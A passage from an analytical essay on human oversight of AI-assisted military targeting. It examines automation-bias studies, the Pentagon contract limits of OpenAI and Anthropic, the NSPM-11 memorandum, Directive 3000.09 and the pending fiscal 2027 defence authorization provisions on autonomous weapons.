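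Wondrasek writes that the doctrine warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". He adds that it acknowledges that AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas but offers no ethical guidelines.

### How well people check a machine

Having a person approve targets protects civilians only if that person would reject a bad one. Psychologists have found in experiments that people tend to trust machines too much, which they call automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The aid was occasionally wrong, but the students could check it against completely reliable instruments.

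When the aid failed to report an event, students who relied on it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. When the aid gave a recommendation that the perfectly reliable instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. These percentages may not carry over to targeting, because the students were in a simulator with no lives at stake. But an officer may have less chance to catch a mistake than the students did, because she has no perfectly reliable instrument to consult.

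In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a larger experiment on military decisions, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with suggestions from either a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were more prone to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If the same is true of officers, a short introduction to Maven could make them worse at checking it than no introduction, while thorough training should help. Horowitz told Schneider that the training and procedures that guide troops in the field do not necessarily apply to senior leaders.

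The machine makes mistakes often enough for this to matter. The Brennan Center reports that in 2024 Maven's algorithms correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time in good weather and only 30% in snow. Those figures are two years old and concern image recognition, not Claude, but an officer who approved every tank such a system found would make many mistakes.

Time pressure makes checking harder. In Gaza, some Israeli soldiers reportedly had only 20 seconds to check a target from a list of 37,000, according to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026). The article argues that such systems keep humans in control only in name. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September made a similar point about American targeting (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

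Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for urgent defence. This would stop the most extreme cases, but the 20-second checks in Gaza would have met the requirement. Wondrasek describes proposals by Eli Talbert that cover how people check targets as well as how fast. An analyst would have to record an initial judgment before seeing how confident the AI was and write a one-sentence reason for that judgment, and a different person would authorise the attack. Neither Anthropic's ban nor OpenAI's published contract clause requires any of this.

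## Whether the limits hold if Pentagon policy changes

OpenAI said on its blog in February that its Pentagon contract refers to the laws and policies on autonomous weapons "as they exist today", and that use of its models must keep to those standards even if the government later changes them. Whether those standards stay fixed matters more for OpenAI's limit than for Anthropic's, because OpenAI's contract clause prohibits only what some other rule already forbids. The most important of those rules is Directive 3000.09, which President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update in June.

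### The date in OpenAI's contract

The published part of the contract gives the directive's date only in the sentence on testing AI before deployment, which begins "Per DoD Directive 3000.09 (dtd 25 January 2023)". The limit on directing autonomous weapons refers only to "law, regulation, or Department policy", and the permission for all lawful purposes refers to "applicable law".

The date fixes at most the duty to test. If the Pentagon dropped that duty, OpenAI could argue that its models must still be tested. It would have a much harder time arguing that a rule on human supervision still applied after the Pentagon dropped it, because the limit itself is undated.

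An X user asked Sam Altman which provision referred to the law as it stood at signing. His colleague Katrina Mulligan answered by quoting the same passage. The user then asked whether the Pentagon took "applicable law" to mean the law at signing or at the time of use. Mulligan replied that "we intended it to mean" the law at signing, without saying how the Pentagon interpreted the term.

### Whether a contract can fix the rules

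Howard and Versweyveld, writing for the research lab Answer.AI three days after the signing, argue that a court would apply the law in force when the Pentagon uses the model. They rely partly on a 1911 Supreme Court case. In 1871 a railroad gave a couple named Mottley free passes for life to settle an injury claim, but it stopped honouring them after Congress banned free passes in 1906. The Court held that the Mottleys could not enforce the contract.

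Howard and Versweyveld's closest precedent is *United States v. Winstar* (1996). Federal regulators had promised favourable accounting treatment to healthy savings banks that took over failing ones, and Congress later abolished that treatment. The banks' contracts required them to comply with "all applicable statutes", which the Court read as a duty to obey new laws as they arose. Howard and Versweyveld add that lawyers who want to fix the law at signing write a "freezing clause", found mainly in international investment agreements. Such clauses would be unnecessary if "applicable law" already meant the law in force at signing.

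The best reply is that the railway case involved the opposite kind of change, because the new law prohibited what the railroad had promised. OpenAI's risk is that the Pentagon relaxes a rule, and the Pentagon could still legally follow the stricter one. Similarly, a driver who promises an employer to stay under 50 miles an hour can keep that promise after the legal limit rises to 70. A promise to follow the stricter rule also wouldn't stop Congress from passing any law it liked.

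*Winstar* also supports OpenAI's position, because the banks won. Congress could change the law, but the government was liable for breaking its promise to them. Howard and Versweyveld doubt that even an explicit freezing clause would hold, since courts protect the government from liability for its "public and general acts". That protection applies more clearly to an act of Congress than to a department rewriting its own internal policy, though a court might extend it.

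But this reply works only if the contract contains a promise that can be enforced, and the published text doesn't contain one. Howard and Versweyveld therefore have the stronger argument on this point. They concede that OpenAI may have left a clause freezing the policy unpublished, which would be surprising, since that clause would be the best evidence for the company's claim. They quote Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, who accepts that the contract holds the Pentagon to its own policy but points out that the Pentagon can "change its own policies whenever it wants".

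If OpenAI turned out to be right, it would have locked in the 2023 directive's terms, which permit autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved. Those terms would still matter in a few cases. For example, a gun that defends a base is exempt from senior review only if an operator, meaning a person, can stop it. If an update to the directive let software supervise the gun, OpenAI's model would still be barred from that role under OpenAI's reading, but not under Howard and Versweyveld's.

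A change of definition could cause more trouble, because it could shrink OpenAI's announced red line as well as the clause. Under the 2023 text, a type of target does not count as a "specific target group". If an update allowed it to, munitions that an officer sends into a valley to find and attack one model of tank would be reclassified as semi-autonomous, with no change to their software. OpenAI's red line covers "autonomous weapons systems" but doesn't define them, so the Pentagon could argue that it no longer covered these munitions. Anthropic's definition would be unaffected, because it depends on whether a human is in the loop, not on how the Pentagon classifies the weapon.

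### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

Trump signed the memorandum, NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026. It directs the national security agencies to adopt AI faster and from more suppliers, and it replaces President Biden's October 2024 memorandum, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. It places no direct duties on AI companies because it is an instruction to the executive branch, but it affects them through their contracts.

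The most important passage for the companies concerns control of a system after delivery. The White House text requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company "possesses the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. The words "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" immediately follow "materially modify", and they could apply only to modifications or to the whole list. A company may have a government-approved off switch only if they apply to the whole list.

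*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, includes separate essays on the memorandum by Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, takes the approval to cover the whole list. That reading is more workable because any company that runs a model in its own data centre can switch it off, so a flat ban on having that capability would rule out most cloud services.

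Under the memorandum, agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that "have repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. Agencies may do so for default, which normally means the supplier broke the contract, or for convenience, which requires no fault. This requirement extends to subcontracts, which matters for Claude because the Pentagon has also used it through Palantir. An agency can grant waivers of up to one year and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum doesn't specify how many incidents make a pattern or give the company a chance to dispute the finding.

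### OpenAI's safety stack under the memorandum

OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its safety stack. But a classifier that blocks a request to choose a target prevents use of the system, so if a military unit depends on the model, the memorandum applies fairly directly to the classifier.

On Nguyen's reading, the Pentagon could approve the classifiers as part of the system, and OpenAI would then need approval for any material change. If OpenAI found that a classifier missed targeting requests when the user typed map coordinates instead of describing a vehicle, it would need the Pentagon's permission to fix the classifier, even though the fix would be meant to block the Pentagon's own requests.

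Advance approval has a sensible purpose. Emil Michael feared that a supplier might cut off software in the middle of an operation, and advance approval addresses that without removing any safeguard the Pentagon has already tested and accepted. It also protects troops from a careless update. But OpenAI needs its safety stack most when the Pentagon considers a use lawful and OpenAI's red line still forbids it, because the contract clause fails in that case. Safeguards that depend on the Pentagon's approval are unlikely to stop it from doing something it has decided to do.

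Refusals that OpenAI trains into the model might last longer, since the company would not be intervening after delivery. The memorandum also affects these, though less directly, by requiring AI systems to be "steerable", which it defines as being able to have their internal behaviour shaped towards given objectives. An official could cite this requirement to demand a model that refuses less. OpenAI says the Pentagon has already demanded such a model.

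OpenAI could avoid some of this conflict by using its classifiers only to detect misuse and report it to the Pentagon, not to block it. The memorandum would not obviously prohibit that. But OpenAI would have evidence that the Pentagon had crossed the red line only after the attack, and the people receiving the report might be the ones who ordered the attack.

### Red lines like Anthropic's

A contract term against fully autonomous weapons would not obviously conflict with the passage on control, because a written ban does not give a company the ability to disable anything. Anthropic could probably even accept a clause banning off switches, since Amodei has said the company's two exceptions do not concern operational decisions.

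The Council on Foreign Relations' introduction to the two essays goes further, describing the memorandum as requiring agencies to drop companies that "repeatedly limit government use of their technology". That requirement isn't in the text, but officials could infer it. The memorandum calls for making the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay", and a company that kept refusing particular uses could be said to obstruct that. Hegseth's January order on "any lawful use" is the more direct obstacle to the companies' limits.

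Parts of the memorandum support Anthropic's argument about reliability. The memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable, which it defines as performing as required "without failure, under given conditions", and robust, which includes performing outside the conditions their designers intended. Anthropic says that today's models are not good enough to choose whom to kill. A Pentagon tester who agreed could cite Trump's memorandum as grounds for keeping Claude out of a weapon, even if Anthropic's contract did not forbid that use. But the tester would decide, and a company that disagreed with a favourable test result could do nothing about it.

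Nguyen thinks the dispute raised two questions: who controls a deployed system, and what it may lawfully do. The memorandum settles the first in the government's favour but leaves open who decides the second. Nguyen lists the AI company, the executive, the courts and Congress as candidates, and favours Congress.

### The overdue directive

The memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. In early December, there was still no public report that he had issued the new version. Vincent's 2 December article on the Pentagon's latest plans for autonomous warfare doesn't mention a revised directive. The Pentagon could have finished one without announcing it, but it published the 2012 and 2023 versions. For now, the 2023 text is the latest public version, so there are no new definitions or human-judgment standard to compare with it.

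Trump's instructions give little indication of what the update will contain. It must account for rapidly evolving AI, respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy. The memorandum doesn't require Hegseth to keep or drop the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". It criticises foreign competitors for using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", which would be hard to reconcile with dropping the standard in the US.

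Hegseth must also review the directive every year. If OpenAI's clause follows current policy, as Howard and Versweyveld argue, its meaning could change with each review.

An update could improve the directive by settling how tightly bound a "specific target group" must be, the gap that Noah Tan described in Just Security, or by specifying how the rules apply when a model in a data centre picks targets for drones. It could also make the limits stricter. Pentagon officials have said that the directive already keeps a human operator in the loop, but it does not. If the new version did so by requiring a person to approve each target, Pentagon policy would require human control in every case, and OpenAI's clause would become close to the flat ban that the company announced.

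Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, was fairly relaxed about the update in June. He wrote in his Council on Foreign Relations essay that people had expected it, that it made sense given how fast technology was changing, and that clearer wording would help because so many outsiders were now reading a document meant for Pentagon staff. But everything depended on the substance, which he did not know. He saw "more continuity than change" in the memorandum as a whole and approved of its emphasis on commanders' responsibility.

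In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Horowitz told the Washington news outlet NOTUS that another reason he isn't very worried is that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. In his essay, he expresses less trust in the politicians in charge. He doubts people will believe that this White House means to carry out a responsible AI policy, and writes that human accountability works only if those who enforce the rules respect "institutional checks and balances".

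These views are compatible if professional testers can resist political pressure, but the directive gives the final decision on a weapon to senior officials, who answer to Hegseth. In March, Horowitz treated a defense secretary who ignores the law as a problem separate from autonomous weapons. By June, he made the whole approach conditional on the people in charge being trustworthy. That gives Amodei's worry about who can refuse an order more weight than Horowitz gave it in March.

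Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth in June to ask what was going into the update and had not heard back when he spoke to NOTUS. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, was more concerned that any policy would be out of date within six months.

### What Congress requires and proposes

Congress has made it harder to change the directive quietly. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2024 requires the secretary of defense to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days after a change. The next year's act requires annual reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon has approved and deployed. Neither provision gives Congress a veto. The notice goes to the committees, so the public might learn of a new rule some time later.

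The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027, finished on 10 June, would go much further by putting both the human-judgment standard and the directive's review process into law (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Hegseth could then rewrite the directive but not abolish the review. The law would bind the Pentagon far more securely than a date in OpenAI's contract, and it would cover every supplier.

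The draft also attaches specific requirements to the standard. Weapons would have to allow supervision by human operators, include a way to intervene or end an engagement, and have a fail-safe that enables manual control. They would also have to send their controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of how they selected targets. NOTUS objects that the bill doesn't spell out what human judgment would look like. The criticism is fair because the requirements describe the weapon more than the person supervising it. An officer could have a stop button and good data but lack the time or training to use them.

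If the final law kept these requirements, a Harpy that its crew could not recall would fail them. The law would therefore come close to prohibiting what Anthropic calls fully autonomous weapons, whichever software they used. But a weapon designed to allow supervision could still be used without it. A commander might launch a drone that has a working link and a stop button but assign nobody to watch it, and the drone would still seem to meet the design requirements.

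The draft's main requirement for how people use these weapons is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Like Altman's similar phrase, this might require only that someone be held accountable after an attack. Liang describes the draft as largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons, and in it the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

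If the draft became a statute requiring operators to be able to take manual control, it would arguably trigger OpenAI's clause, which applies where law "requires human control". The clause would then bar OpenAI's models from directing a weapon that nobody could stop, but probably not from choosing targets while an operator supervised. This assumes that the contract follows the law as it changes. If the contract refers to the law of February 2026, as Mulligan says OpenAI intended, the new statute would bind the Pentagon but would not widen OpenAI's contractual limit.

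Two other provisions cover uses that the companies' limits handle poorly. NOTUS reports that the bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". This would extend the directive's standard to systems like Maven, which the directive does not cover, but the standard would be as vague for those systems as it is for weapons. The bill would also prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", which is firmer than the "should not" in current law. The prohibition would not stop AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons, a use that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to ban in a separate bill.

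The committee would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These records could help investigators after a strike like the one on a girls' school in Iran, which American forces hit by mistake, reportedly because outdated data labelled it a military facility. The Pentagon's operational test office would do much of the testing, but the administration has proposed cutting its budget by two-thirds, which could leave it with too few people to make a strict testing rule effective.

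The House bill is weaker because it leaves more of the decisions to the Pentagon. It would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues. If the House wording prevailed, Congress would be requiring an update that Trump had already ordered.

The Senate provisions had support from both parties. They came largely from a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority included them in its version of the defence bill. The defence bill then stalled for other reasons. On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to move towards debating it, short of the 60 votes needed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that Democrats blocked it because they opposed the war in Iran. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to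 212, and attached a voter identification bill that Senate Republican leaders said lacked the votes to pass.

In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate committee's draft rather than a bill passed by the full Senate. There was no report of a final bill in early December. That is not unusual, since the previous five defence authorization acts all became law in the second half of December. But this Congress ends in early January, and if it has not passed the bill by then, the next Congress will have to start again.
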